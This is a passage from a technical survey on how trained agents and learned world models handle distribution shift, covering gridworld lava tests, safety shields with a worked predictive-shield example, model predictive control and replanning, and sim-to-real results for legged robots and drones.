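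All these tests used a simulator in place of reality, except the driving test, which used a neural reconstruction of a recorded drive. The method also needs a recording of the failure, so it cannot protect the robot from the first one. Its results can guide later retraining by identifying situations where the model needs more data.

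## Gridworld tests with and without a safety check

In a gridworld, researchers can change one cell without changing anything else. Since 2017 they have used gridworlds to test how trained agents perform under distribution shift. The first agents tested had neither a learned model nor a safety check, and later ones had one or both.

### The lava world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments from DeepMind, including one for distribution shift called the lava world. In it, the agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 50, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The bridge stays in one place throughout training but is one cell higher or lower in the test.

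Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, which learns a value for each action, and A2C, which adjusts its policy directly. Neither agent learns a model of the environment. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 on the test map and A2C averaged −78.5. Sometimes the agents ran straight at the lava, and other times they bumped into the same wall until the episode ended.

The agents observed every cell of the grid, so they could see that the bridge had moved. But an agent trained on a single map can earn the full reward by memorising a route, and nothing in its training encourages it to look at the lava. Leike and colleagues deliberately used only one map, because the moved bridge would be just another variation to an agent trained on many lava worlds.

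The average score doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. An agent stuck against a wall for all 100 steps scores −100, which is worse than either average, even though it never touches the lava.

Leike and colleagues suggest two remedies. The agent could sense the lava while moving and steer around it. Alternatively, it could choose the route furthest from the lava on the training map in advance, so that a one-cell shift in the lava does less harm. The second remedy also protects against changes between sensor readings.

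Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the lava world to four language models from 2025. The models had no training on the task, and the prompt did not state the goal or the rewards. With a limit of 50 steps, their average scores ranged from −54.7 to −6.5; the best possible score is about 40. In one episode, GPT-5-mini walked around the lava to the goal. In another, it moved up when lava was directly above it, because it had wrongly inferred that it was lined up with the gap. Smaller models did well after reinforcement learning on this environment, but since they were trained on the task, their results give little evidence about transfer without retraining.

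### Counting catastrophes separately

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested agents on 5 × 5 grids with one lava cell and one goal. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping on the lava, and 0 if it had done neither after 50 steps. On unseen grids, they counted catastrophes (stepping on the lava) separately from acceptable failures (running out of time).

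Kenton and colleagues trained a DQN agent, which estimates action values with a neural network, on up to 1,000 grids and then switched off learning. The agent still stepped on the lava in some unseen grids. This test was easier than the lava world because the same random generator produced the training grids and the unseen ones. They cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly across similar grids after training on 10,000 of them, but they consider training on so many environments impractical for many real tasks.

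Two modifications made catastrophes much rarer. One was averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained networks. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, one of the nine networks gave the highest value to a move into the lava, but the average did not. The other was a blocker, a classifier trained on recorded states and actions to predict whether an action leads directly to a catastrophe. If the blocker rejects the agent's highest-valued action, the agent tries the next best, and the episode ends if no action passes. With more than 100 training grids, the agent with a blocker solved fewer unseen grids than plain DQN, possibly because the blocker also rejected harmless moves.

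A blocker of this kind checks only the next move, which is enough in a grid because the fatal move is always the last one. In CoinRun, a simulated platform game, an agent that jumps towards lava lands in it several steps later and can't turn back in mid-air. Averaging over five agents did not significantly reduce these falls. Disagreement among their value estimates helped predict a fall one step ahead when the agents had trained on only ten levels, but it helped less for predictions further ahead or after training on more levels.

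### Learned models in unfamiliar lava grids

*A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares several ways of using a learned model in 8 × 8 lava grids. Each training episode used a new grid in which every eligible cell had a 35% chance of being lava, and the agent had to cross between the left and right edges, starting from either one. In the tests, the agent had to cross between the top and bottom edges, and the chance of lava ranged from 25% to 55%. The effects of moves and lava were the same as in training, and all of the agent's parameters stayed fixed.

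The best agent searched through its learned model before each move, much as MuZero does. It also limited its predictions to a few cells it selected as relevant, and a planner without this restriction did worse. The Dyna agent, which used its model only to generate extra training data, learned poorly even on the training grids. When Dyna used the true rules of the environment instead of a learned model, it did relatively well on the training grids, but on the test grids it was not significantly better than an agent with no model.

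The model in that comparison was perfect, so model error can't explain the result. More likely, the value estimates did not carry over to the new layouts. In the same study, a search that expanded the branches with the highest estimated values did significantly worse on the test grids than one that expanded branches at random, which supports this explanation. A frozen Dyna agent has only its value estimates to rely on, so planning at deployment seems like a natural addition.

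But planning can also introduce errors. *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes Skipper, an agent that imagines possible waypoints, estimates the distances between them and plans a route from one to the next. After training on 50 lava grids, Skipper generalised to other lava densities better than the comparison agents. A version that imagined new waypoints whenever it replanned did best. However, Skipper sometimes tried to reach waypoints that did not exist.

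Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied this failure in a lava grid where the agent must collect a sword and a shield before meeting a monster. The agent can't drop either item, but after it picks up the sword, a learned model may still generate a next target state in which the agent doesn't have it. If the planner treats that target as reachable, the plan will depend on a value that the agent can never obtain.

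Zhao and colleagues address this with a second network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a proposed target. Training pushes the estimate towards infinity for targets that the agent can't reach, and the planner rejects those. The researchers report far fewer plans with unreachable targets and better performance. But the check is also learned, so it can't guarantee that the agent stays out of the lava.

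### Shields

A safety shield can give a guarantee because its designers supply a description of the dangers and of what each action can lead to, rather than leaving it to learn the dangers from examples. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) state the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for claims such as "the agent never enters the lava", and construct a shield that enforces it. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace the agent's choice if it would break the rule.

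*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect of a shield in MiniGrid, a widely used family of gridworlds. In one task, the agent can slip into lava. The shield uses a model of the grid to compute the risk of every action in every state, then removes the actions that exceed a threshold, which keeps the agent some distance from the lava. Agents trained with shields earned high rewards early and broke the safety rule only a few times. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

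The simplest shield for a deployed agent stops it whenever it is about to do something unsafe, which can leave the agent stuck. Jin and colleagues built a predictive shield for Dyna-Q that is meant to avoid this by planning around the danger.

### How the predictive shield works

The shield starts from a safety-relevant model, which gives the set F(s, a) of states that can follow action a in state s, but not their probabilities. If a robot moving right might slip and end up in the cell below its target, F(s, a) contains both cells.

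The shield also needs a fallback controller. At each time step t, this controller assigns a set of permitted actions Cₜ(s) to each state. Write Dom(Cₜ) for the states in which it permits at least one action. The controller has to meet two conditions:

1. Every state in Dom(Cₜ) satisfies the safety rule at time t.
2. Every permitted action leads only to states in Dom(Cₜ₊₁).

An agent that starts in Dom(C₀) and takes only permitted actions therefore always has another permitted action and never breaks the safety rule. Checking only whether the next cell is free gives a weaker guarantee. In CoinRun, such a controller would forbid the take-off, because every continuation of that jump ends in lava. Jin and colleagues assume that the controller already exists. In their grids, the fallback action is to stop.

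A standard shield carries out the agent's action a if F(s, a) lies entirely within Dom(Cₜ₊₁), and otherwise substitutes a permitted action. The predictive shield also follows the trained policy through the safety-relevant model for N + 1 steps and checks that every state it could reach is within the controller's domain. A horizon of N = 0 therefore checks the next step, and N = 1 checks the next two.

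If the policy passes, the agent takes its usual action. If it fails, the agent plans locally:

1. It copies the rows of its trained Q-table for all states within N + 1 steps into a temporary table.
2. It picks a random state within N steps and an action there. If the shield would reject that action, the fallback takes its place. The agent looks up the outcome in its learned model and uses it to update the value of the action it first picked.
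3. After K such updates, it chooses the action with the highest value in the temporary table, or occasionally a random one.

In either case, the shield checks the chosen action again before the agent carries it out. The agent then records the observed result in its learned model.

The second step makes the plan account for the shield. A move into an obstacle gets the value of standing still, because the agent would stay where it is. The original Q-table stays unchanged, so the agent can return to its old route as soon as that route is safe again. Jin and colleagues considered updating the original table instead, but rejected this because Dyna-Q performs poorly when a move that was unsafe at first becomes safe later.

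### A blocked path by hand

The six-cell floor from the first section shows the difference the horizon makes. The rewards are unchanged, and the agent again has to get from A to C, either through B or by the detour through D, E and F in the top row. After training, an obstacle appears on B.

Let γ be 0.9, let the agent make no random moves, and let each update replace the old value completely. Ties go to the first action in the order Jin and colleagues use (up, down, left, right, stop). Moves off the edge are unavailable.

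In A, the trained table gives 8 for going right, 6.2 for stopping and 4.58 for going up. The simple shield blocks the move to the right and makes the agent stop. Because the table hasn't changed, the agent tries to go right again at the next step and never leaves A.

With N = 0, the predictive shield also rejects the move, but the agent now updates its temporary values for A:

| Update in A | Right | Stop | Up |
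|---|---|---|---|
| Trained values | 8 | 6.2 | 4.58 |
| Right, replaced by stop | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.58 |
| Stop | 6.2 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Right, replaced by stop | 4.58 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Right, replaced by stop | 3.12 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Stop | 3.12 | 3.12 | 4.58 |

The first update, for example, gives −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. Going up now has the highest value, and the agent moves to D.

In D, the agent again consults the original table, which gives 6.2 both for going down, on the old route through B, and for going right. The agent breaks the tie by choosing down. The one-step check passes because cell A is free, so the agent returns to A and will move between A and D indefinitely.

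With N = 1, the agent again goes up from A, but in D the check looks two steps ahead and finds that going down leads to A and then into the obstacle. The agent updates its temporary values for D and the cells next to it. The value of going down falls to 3.12, while the value of going right stays at 6.2, so the agent moves right to E. There the trained policy would go down into B, but the check rejects that move and its value falls to 6.2. The agent instead goes right to F, which has a value of 8, and then down to C. Its return is 4.58, the best possible with B blocked.

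A longer detour could trap the agent with N = 1 in the same way. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a short horizon can produce endless loops, and they keep a small chance of a random safe move so that the agent eventually escapes.

### Two changed maps

Jin and colleagues built their tests with the *AI Safety Gridworlds* software, on grids of 6 × 6 or 7 × 7 cells. The agent observes only its own coordinates. In the first test, new obstacles fill four cells across the route the agent learned. In the second, a gate that was always open in training stays closed until the third time step.

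The table shows each agent's number of steps divided by the fewest possible, averaged over six starting cells per map, along with the computing time per step. "Retrained" means Dyna-Q trained again on the changed map.

| Agent | New obstacles | Delayed gate | Seconds per step, obstacles | Seconds per step, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q without a shield | Collides | Collides | – | – |
| Dyna-Q, retrained | 1.000 | 1.354 | 0.718 | 0.729 |
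| Simple shield | Gets stuck | 1.000 | – | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Gets stuck | 1.073 | – | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 | 1.150 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 | 1.764 | 0.965 |

Jin and colleagues record both colliding and getting stuck as an infinite number of steps, which hides the distinction Kenton and colleagues make between the two. The unshielded agent drives into the new obstacle. The agents with the simple shield and with N = 0 stay safe but don't finish. With one more step of lookahead than N = 0, the agent finishes by a route only 6% longer than the shortest. Jin and colleagues attribute the extra length to the occasional random moves.

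The agent with the simple shield has an advantage at the gate because it waits there and goes through as soon as the gate opens. Jin and colleagues call this advantage incidental. If the gate stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the way around would be better, but this agent would still wait. The predictive agent starts on the way around because it plans as if a closed gate will stay closed. When the gate opens, the old route passes the safety check again and the predictive agent returns to it. In their illustrated example, it arrives four steps before the retrained agent.

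Retraining gives the worst finishing time here, probably because the Q-table has an entry for each position but none for the time. The same move at the gate fails early in the episode and succeeds later, and a single value can't represent both. So the result shows a weakness of this Q-table more than a general advantage of shields over retraining.

On the map with new obstacles, N = 1 takes 60% more time per step than the retrained agent, and N = 2 takes about two and a half times as much. The extra time is smaller at the gate. Even the retrained agent needs about 0.7 seconds per step, which is long for a table lookup, so much of the time may be overhead unrelated to planning. The increase with the horizon is therefore more informative than the absolute times. A robot that has to react several times a second would need a much faster implementation.

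### What the guarantee assumes

Jin and colleagues say that their approach is robust to distribution shifts, such as those between simulation and reality, without additional training. They prove that an agent with this shield never breaks the safety rule if it starts within the fallback controller's domain. The proof takes one line, because the shield lets only permitted actions through. But the theorem requires a fallback controller built for the environment where the agent is deployed.

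This requirement matters a great deal in these experiments because the agent sees only its own coordinates and learned its Q-table and model on the old map, which didn't include the new obstacles. Information about them comes from the shield, which has access at every step to which cells are blocked. In effect, the tests show that an agent with an outdated model can get around an obstacle if it gets the obstacle's location from another source.

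*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) states that a shield guarantees safety only if its model includes every transition that can occur while the shield's assumptions hold. Suppose the six-cell floor is slippery, and an agent moving right from E sometimes slides down into B. If the shield's model lists only F as the outcome, the shield allows the move and the agent will eventually hit the obstacle. If the model also lists B, the shield blocks the move. The agent is then safe but can't get past E, so it never reaches its goal.

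Designers of shields for less predictable environments face the same choice. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield for a driving simulator. The shield needed a deterministic model, so it used a cautious one that matched the simulator most of the time. This was enough to enforce the rule in the experiments, but the model had to be adjusted for each application. If the real world differs from the model, the shield may have to act in situations the model treated as impossible.

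Moving obstacles make cautious planning difficult. Jin and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that can move one cell per step, which by the third step of a prediction could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of their grids. There may be no route that avoids all of these cells, and a plan that avoids only some of them is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

A robot can keep the safety guarantee without a map if the obstacles stand still. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), the shield treats everything outside the robot's view as unsafe. As the robot sees more, it computes a new shield, but it keeps using the old one until the new one covers its position. The robot provably stays safe and always has a safe action available. The shields kept the robot safe in every test, and adapting them was up to five times faster than recomputing them from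 scratch. The robot still needs reliable obstacle sensors and a correct model of its own movement.

A shield's safety model can also be learned. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reviews methods that build an approximate safety model while the agent trains, or adjust the model to fit what the agent observes. These methods can provide provable safety only if the learned model's accuracy is formally guaranteed. Robots that rely on cameras usually have to use learned safety filters that lack such guarantees.

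Finding a good route requires further assumptions. Jin and colleagues argue that the temporary values converge to the best safe ones if the learned model is complete, the horizon covers every state the agent can reach, the environment is static, and the settings, including the number of updates, are suitable. Their experiments relax some of these conditions by using short horizons and a moving gate. The good results are therefore empirical, and they come from two maps.

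The learned model isn't strictly frozen, because the agent still records transitions, but these probably make little difference in these tests. Free cells behave as they did in training, so most new entries would repeat old ones, and the shield handles the blocked cells. Without a comparison in which the agent stops recording, though, how much these updates contribute is unknown.

In these experiments, "reality" is an edited grid without friction, delays or misread sensors. Every move works exactly as it did in training, and the agent always knows where it is. The results support the claim that, when the layout changes and the shield has the correct new layout, local planning can recover most of the lost performance without changing the trained Q-table, but they don't establish robustness to the move from simulation to reality.

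### When a hidden rule changes

A change in the environment's rules can make an agent fail at its task without creating any danger. *NovGrid* (2022) adds such changes to MiniGrid. In one, a locked door that used to open with one key now needs a different one. Trying the wrong key breaks no safety rule, so a safety shield would not block it.

The predictive agent of Jin and colleagues would have particular trouble here because it consults its learned model only when its usual action fails the safety check. It would record in that model that the old key no longer works, but trying the key always passes the check. The agent would therefore keep following its trained Q-table and could try the same key forever.

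Earlier experiments with such a switch measured how well agents adapt to it. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) changed the key after 50,000 episodes, when all the agents had settled on a policy. It compared an agent that learns symbolic rules with baselines including DreamerV2, an earlier Dreamer agent.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen model with one that changes during deployment. The agent has 24 steps to find the key that opens a locked door, enter the next room and lift a box. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never works. The blue one opens it for the first 20 episodes and the green one for the next 20, and the agent isn't told about the switch.

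Two versions of the task have an additional hidden rule. In one, the agent can lift the box only when its hands are empty and the door is shut, so it has to drop the key and close the door behind it. In the other, the key unlocks the door without opening it, so the agent has to operate the door again with empty hands. A third version has the key switch but no additional rule.

The frozen agent uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to propose actions and predict their outcomes. EvoBelief uses the same model but adds rules that it learns from experience. The table shows the percentage of episodes each agent solved. The first two rows combine the two versions with an additional rule, on layouts not used to develop the method.

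| Task | Agent | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key switch and an additional hidden rule | Frozen | 2.5 | 0 |
| Key switch and an additional hidden rule | EvoBelief | 63.3 | 75.8 |
| Key switch only | Frozen | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Key switch only | EvoBelief | 83.3 | 78.3 |

Overall, the frozen agent solved 3 of the 240 episodes with an additional hidden rule (1.3%). The hidden rules account for nearly all of this failure, since the agent was already failing these episodes before the switch. In episodes without a hidden rule, it solved about half, both before and after the switch.

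The switch could hardly have hurt this agent, because it had never learned that the blue key works. Its predictions came from the language model's general expectation that a red key opens a red door, and were equally wrong in both halves. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a frozen model contradicts the environment from the start. Testing a model that was right in training and later became outdated would require training an agent on the blue-key rule and then freezing it.

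In one sequence of episodes that Wang, Yuan and colleagues describe, EvoBelief had a working rule for the blue key when the switch came. Its plans failed in episodes 21 and 22, and it then withdrew the rule, which a frozen agent could not have done. EvoBelief succeeded again in episode 24 and confirmed a rule for the green key in episode 26.

EvoBelief keeps the language model's weights fixed but updates a description of the current situation, which the agent discards after each episode, and a collection of rules, which it keeps between episodes. Each rule describes the effect of an action under certain conditions. The agent can use a rule in planning only after evidence from at least two episodes supports it, and it narrows or withdraws the rule when later observations contradict it.

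These rules are the agent's model of how its environment works, and the agent rewrites them during deployment. EvoBelief therefore shows adaptation with a frozen language model, and its results aren't evidence that a frozen world model transfers. MechanismGrid tests another approach, in which an agent is trained in advance to infer changed rules from recent experience without storing new ones.

EvoBelief also depends on experimenting. When Wang, Yuan and colleagues prevented it from trying actions purely to test a rule, its success rate on the layouts used for development fell from 79.2% to 0.4%. Trying the wrong key in a grid uses up a few steps, but an experiment on a physical robot can be expensive or irreversible. They suggest that these experiments would need explicit risk limits or human approval.

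## Replanning from fresh observations

A frozen agent can't correct its model, but under model predictive control it can start each new plan from its real position, as the cart did in the first section. Engineers also call this receding-horizon planning, because the end of the plan moves forward with the robot.

Suppose a robot starts at 0 metres and has to stop at 10. No command can exceed 1, and the robot's model predicts that a command of size u moves it u metres. In reality, the command moves it 1.2u metres. If the robot plans ten commands of 1 and carries them all out without checking its position, it ends at 12 metres.

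Now let the robot observe its position after each command and plan again with the same wrong model. It gives eight commands of 1, which take it to 9.6 metres, and then starts to correct:

| Step | Position before (m) | Command | Position after (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.4 | 1 | 9.6 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 10.08 |
| 10 | 10.08 | −0.08 | 9.984 |
| 11 | 9.984 | 0.016 | 10.003 |

Near the target, the robot commands the remaining distance x and moves 1.2x, which leaves −0.2x. If the real robot moves k times as far as predicted, each new plan multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − k. The distance shrinks for any k between 0 and 2, so the robot would still settle at 10 metres even if it moved almost twice as far as predicted. With k = 2.2 the factor is −1.2, and each correction overshoots by more than the last. If k is negative, perhaps because a motor is connected backwards, the robot drives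 away from its target however often it replans.

*Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) proves a more general result for controllers designed on one model and used on a system that differs from it. When the controlled system is stable, its stability counteracts the build-up of model error over time, and the resulting bounds hold for every planning horizon. The simulation lemma leaves out this effect, which comes from the factor 1 − k in the example.

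### When the correction comes too late

If the floor had a drop at 10.05 metres, the replanning robot would fall on its ninth step, which takes it to 10.08 metres. Without the drop, two more steps would bring it within 4 millimetres of the target.

An error is recoverable if the agent can still reach its goal afterwards without breaking a safety constraint, and irreversible if it can't. The same 20% model error can be recoverable on one floor and irreversible on another. Because a robot can make up lost time but can't undo a fall, feedback protects performance better than it protects safety.

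Smaller steps would have saved this robot. It never overshoots by more than a fifth of its largest command, so if each command were at most 0.2 metres and followed by an observation, it would never pass 10.04 metres. The designers could choose that command limit only if they knew roughly how wrong the model might be.

Replanning can make up for a crude model when the robot has room for error. In *Learning Forward Dynamics Model and Informed Trajectory Sampler for Safe Quadruped Navigation*, Kim, Kim and Hwangbo (2022) tested a planner on a simulated four-legged robot. The planner looks 6 seconds ahead and replans twice a second. They compared a learned model with a crude one that assumes the robot follows every command exactly. With one obstacle in each 5-metre square of ground, the robot reached its goal without a collision in about 98% of runs with either model. With one in each 2.3-metre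 square, it succeeded in 83.2% of runs with the learned model and 76.5% with the crude one. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the crude model also forecasts collisions as yes or no, while the learned one gives a probability.

### How far to plan, and how often

An agent that replans frequently still needs to look ahead. A robot that takes four seconds to stop must plan at least that far ahead, or it will detect a wall too late to avoid it. The shielded agent in the previous section had the same problem. It replanned constantly but checked only one step ahead, and it went back and forth between two cells.

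Prediction errors accumulate over a long plan, so the planner may choose its first action to reach a distant outcome that the model has badly overestimated. The next plan can discard the rest of the sequence, but by then the robot has carried out the first action.

The replanning rate determines how long an error can grow before the robot reacts. If the robot in the example checks its position only after every fifth command, it is at 6 metres when it makes its second plan. It then executes four commands of 1 and reaches 10.8 metres before it checks again.

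Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, derive a bound on the cost of following an old plan for m steps. Let E be the accumulated prediction error, C the cost of the best possible course of action, and G the most that a small deviation can grow over the m steps. The extra cost is at most proportional to

√(m G² C E) + m G² E

If deviations can grow by 10% per step, G can reach 1.1ᵐ. For the same E, the factor mG² is then 1.2 when the robot replans at every step and 67 when it replans every ten steps. This gives an upper limit on the loss, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

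Growth also varies within a task. Near the hinge of a door, a small movement of the robot's hand turns the door a long way, so an old plan goes wrong quickly there. AdaReP therefore adjusts its schedule as it runs. It replans when the robot's state differs from the old plan's prediction by more than a tolerance

ε = ε₀ exp(−a d) exp(−b L)

where d is the recent deviation, L is the recent change in state per unit of action, and ε₀, a and b are settings. The learned weights stay unchanged. On a real Franka arm that opened doors and rearranged T-shaped blocks, AdaReP succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, and replanning at every step succeeded in 34. AdaReP needed over 80% fewer model queries. The difference of two trials could easily be chance, but the saving is large. The experiment compares two schedules on the same arm, so it doesn't measure a transfer gap.

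### Fresh observations or more search

A robot may do better with frequent replanning for reasons other than fresh observations correcting its model's errors. A planner that replans less often also tries fewer action sequences, as *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) points out, and is more likely to overfit its approximate model.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, separated these effects in a short-range version of the simulated Push-T task. They trained ten sets of networks to predict how the pusher and the block move, and gave each the same 64 tasks. They also ran the planner with the simulator itself in place of the learned model, so that its predictions were exact. The table shows the number of tasks solved, averaged over the ten sets for the learned model:

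| Replans every | Learned model | Exact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 33.7 | 60 |
| 2 steps | 29.4 | 51 |
| 3 steps | 21.4 | 43 |
| 4 steps | 16.8 | 42 |
| 6 steps | 12.9 | 24 |

Replanning at every step instead of every fourth step solved 17 more tasks with the learned model and 18 more with exact predictions, so frequent replanning helped about as much when there was almost no prediction error to correct. Each new plan also brings another search, with a horizon that reaches a little further into the task.

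Replanning at every step also uses about four times as much computation. When Zhang and colleagues gave the four-step schedule the same amount of computation through extra rounds of search, it solved 34.2 tasks, matching replanning at every step. When they used the computation for more candidates per round instead, it solved only 23.5. They did not test extra rounds together with replanning at every step, so the combination may solve more tasks than either alone.

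These results are for the physics the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues then changed the simulator's damping so that the block, which had stopped almost at once in training, kept sliding after the pusher stopped. Using the frozen learned model and replanning at every step, the planner solved between 4.0 and 23.0 tasks, depending on the setting, down from 33.7. With exact predictions of the new physics, the same planner still solved 44 to 56. So most of the tasks remained solvable, and fresh observations did not make up for the outdated model.

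Feedback helped the robot recover in the worked example but not here. One likely reason is that the robot could simply reverse. A pusher that sends the block too far can recover by travelling around it and pushing from the other side, but this may take longer than the 35 steps allowed in each episode.

Zhang and colleagues also tested rules for deciding when to replan. One reacts to deviation from the old plan, as AdaReP does, but with a fixed tolerance. At the settings chosen in advance, no rule solved clearly more tasks than random replanning at the same average rate. Some rules did better at more sensitive settings, but none clearly beat a schedule copied from a different task. Both these rules and the copied schedule replanned more in the early steps, when most successes are decided. This suggests that replanning early may matter more than reacting to what happens during a run. It doesn't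 contradict the savings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which used a different planner and rule.

### A learned model for a walking robot

The most detailed example of this kind of planner on a real robot comes from ETH Zurich. Roth, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation*, trained a model for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A forward dynamics model predicts future states from current observations and a sequence of commands. This one takes three inputs:

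- a height scan of the ground around the robot;
- half a second of the robot's recent motion, including its velocity, tilt, joint positions and past commands;
- ten velocity commands, each with a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate.

The model outputs ten future poses, half a second apart, and a risk of failure for each. A pose is a position on the ground plus a heading. The network estimates how much the robot's actual velocity will differ from each command, and the program adds up the corrected velocities to get the poses. If a command of 1 metre per second produces only 0.8 on a ramp, the right correction is −0.2.

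The record of recent motion lets the model adjust to the ground without changing its weights. Removing the body measurements raised the position error after 5 seconds from 0.14 to 1.22 metres on flat ground, but the difference was much smaller on terrain with obstacles.

The planner is a form of model predictive control called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It starts from the previous best command sequence ā, adds random changes δaᵢ to make many candidates, and scores each with a reward Rᵢ. It then updates the sequence with a weighted average of the changes:

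ā ← ā + Σ wᵢ δaᵢ,  where wᵢ = exp((Rᵢ − R_max)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((Rⱼ − R_max)/τ)

R_max is the highest reward in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the weights favor the better candidates. Suppose τ is 1 and three candidates have rewards of 10, 9 and 5. Their weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. If they change the first forward speed by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5, the planner raises that speed by 0.12. The cross-entropy method would instead keep the best few candidates and ignore the rest. The planner evaluates 2,048 trajectories and replans seven times a second on the robot's own computer.

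The reward favours paths that end near the goal and penalises any path whose predicted risk crosses a threshold. It also counts the risk of neighbouring paths. This gives some protection against model exploitation, because a path the model wrongly rates as safe will often lie beside others it rates correctly.

Roth and colleagues compared their model with Kim and colleagues' model and with the assumption that the robot moves exactly as commanded. Averaged over the simulated terrains, the position error after 5 seconds was 41% lower than with Kim and colleagues' model and 71% lower than with the simple assumption. For navigation they replaced the simple assumption with a planner that scores the terrain by hand-designed rules. The table shows the percentage of simulated runs in which the robot reached its goal:

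| Planner | Walls, pillars and mazes | Stairs and ramps as well |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | 78.3 | 48.8 |
| Hand-designed terrain rules | 82.5 | 33.1 |

The gap is larger on stairs and ramps partly because of the sensors. Kim and colleagues' model uses a laser scanner that scans only one horizontal slice of its surroundings, in which stairs look like a wall. Roth and colleagues also trained this model only on the simpler obstacles for this test, because training on stairs had made its collision predictions too unreliable for planning.

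Safety is harder to judge from these numbers because Roth and colleagues report success rates, path lengths and times for the planners, but no separate collision rate. On terrain with obstacles, the new model failed to flag about 13% of the command sequences that ended in failure. Replanning seven times a second gives it more chances to detect a danger, but these don't help if it makes the same error about an obstacle each time. Removing the risk penalty lowered success by only 2.5 percentage points among the simpler obstacles and 4.6 on stairs and ramps. This is probably because the model is trained to hold the predicted position still once a failure occurs, so a path that ends in a collision also ends short of the goal.

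### Which ANYmal result is zero-shot

Roth and colleagues call their planner zero-shot because an engineer can change its objective without retraining the model. The term does not refer here to moving from simulation to reality without real training data.

On recordings of the real robot in a forest, on snow and on pavement, the model trained only in simulation predicted positions more accurately than did assuming that the robot moves as commanded. However, the team had used real measurements to tune parts of the simulator.

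Roth and colleagues then continued training on a mix of simulated and real data. On new recordings from similar places, the average position error fell by a further 34% in the forest, 31% on snow and 30% on pavement. This result is no longer zero-shot, but it shows how much error the simulation-only model still had, even on pavement. The real data came from a human operator steering the robot safely, so they contain no collisions, and the model can't learn from them what a real collision looks like.

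These tests measure prediction on recordings, not navigation. The robot also navigated real terrain. According to the description of the experiments, those runs used the model trained only in simulation, but the figure caption also mentions real training data. Roth and colleagues show examples of the runs but give no success rate, so it is unknown how much of the 74% to 88% success in simulation carries over to the real robot.

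### Flying without sensors

In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) tested what happens when a drone stops receiving fresh observations. They trained Dreamer-style agents in simulation, using four ways of placing obstacles, and ran them on a real quadrotor without further training. The agents receive a depth image and the drone's own state, and output velocity commands. Like other Dreamer agents, they follow a trained policy and don't plan during flight.

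In the longest test, the drone flew through a corridor with obstacles. It received real observations for 2.5 seconds, then none for 5 seconds, and repeated this cycle until it reached the goal. During each 5-second gap, the world model predicted the next depth image and state, and the policy acted on those predictions. The drone covered 24.7 metres in 27.9 seconds without a collision. It flew without real observations for 66% of the time and 76% of the distance.

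The predictions got worse during each window without sensor data and recovered when the data returned. The mean squared error of the reconstruction rose from 0.030 in the first half-second to 0.048 beyond 5 seconds. The weights did not change, so the recovery came entirely from updating the latent state with new observations.

The reported figures imply that the drone flew at about 1 metre per second while blind, or roughly 5 metres per blind window. If the model had misjudged the speed by 5%, its predicted position would have been off by about 25 centimetres by the end of the window. That may be tolerable in a wide corridor with stationary obstacles, but a person who stepped into the corridor during a blind window would not appear in the predictions.

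In a shorter test, the drone had to fly 12 metres past two panels and permanently lost its sensors after 2.5 seconds. Agents trained in each of the four ways reached the area around the goal without a collision. A standard autopilot handled low-level control throughout, so the control loop that kept the drone level probably still received sensor data after the navigation policy had lost it.

This is direct evidence of zero-shot transfer on hardware, because a model learned in simulation predicted a real flight well enough to steer by for several seconds without sensor updates. However, Zanatta and colleagues describe only a few indoor flights and recommend regular sensor updates for longer ones, so the result doesn't show that flying without sensors is as safe as flying with them.

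### More search in unfamiliar settings

If a model is somewhat wrong in a new environment, a planner could try to compensate by searching longer before each move. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that much longer searches helped MuZero in Go but not in Atari, though it had trained on these games.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained MuZero agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man, and tested them on new kinds of maze. More search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. When the search used the game's true rules instead of the learned model, it helped somewhat more, and performance began to decline only at 3,125 simulations.

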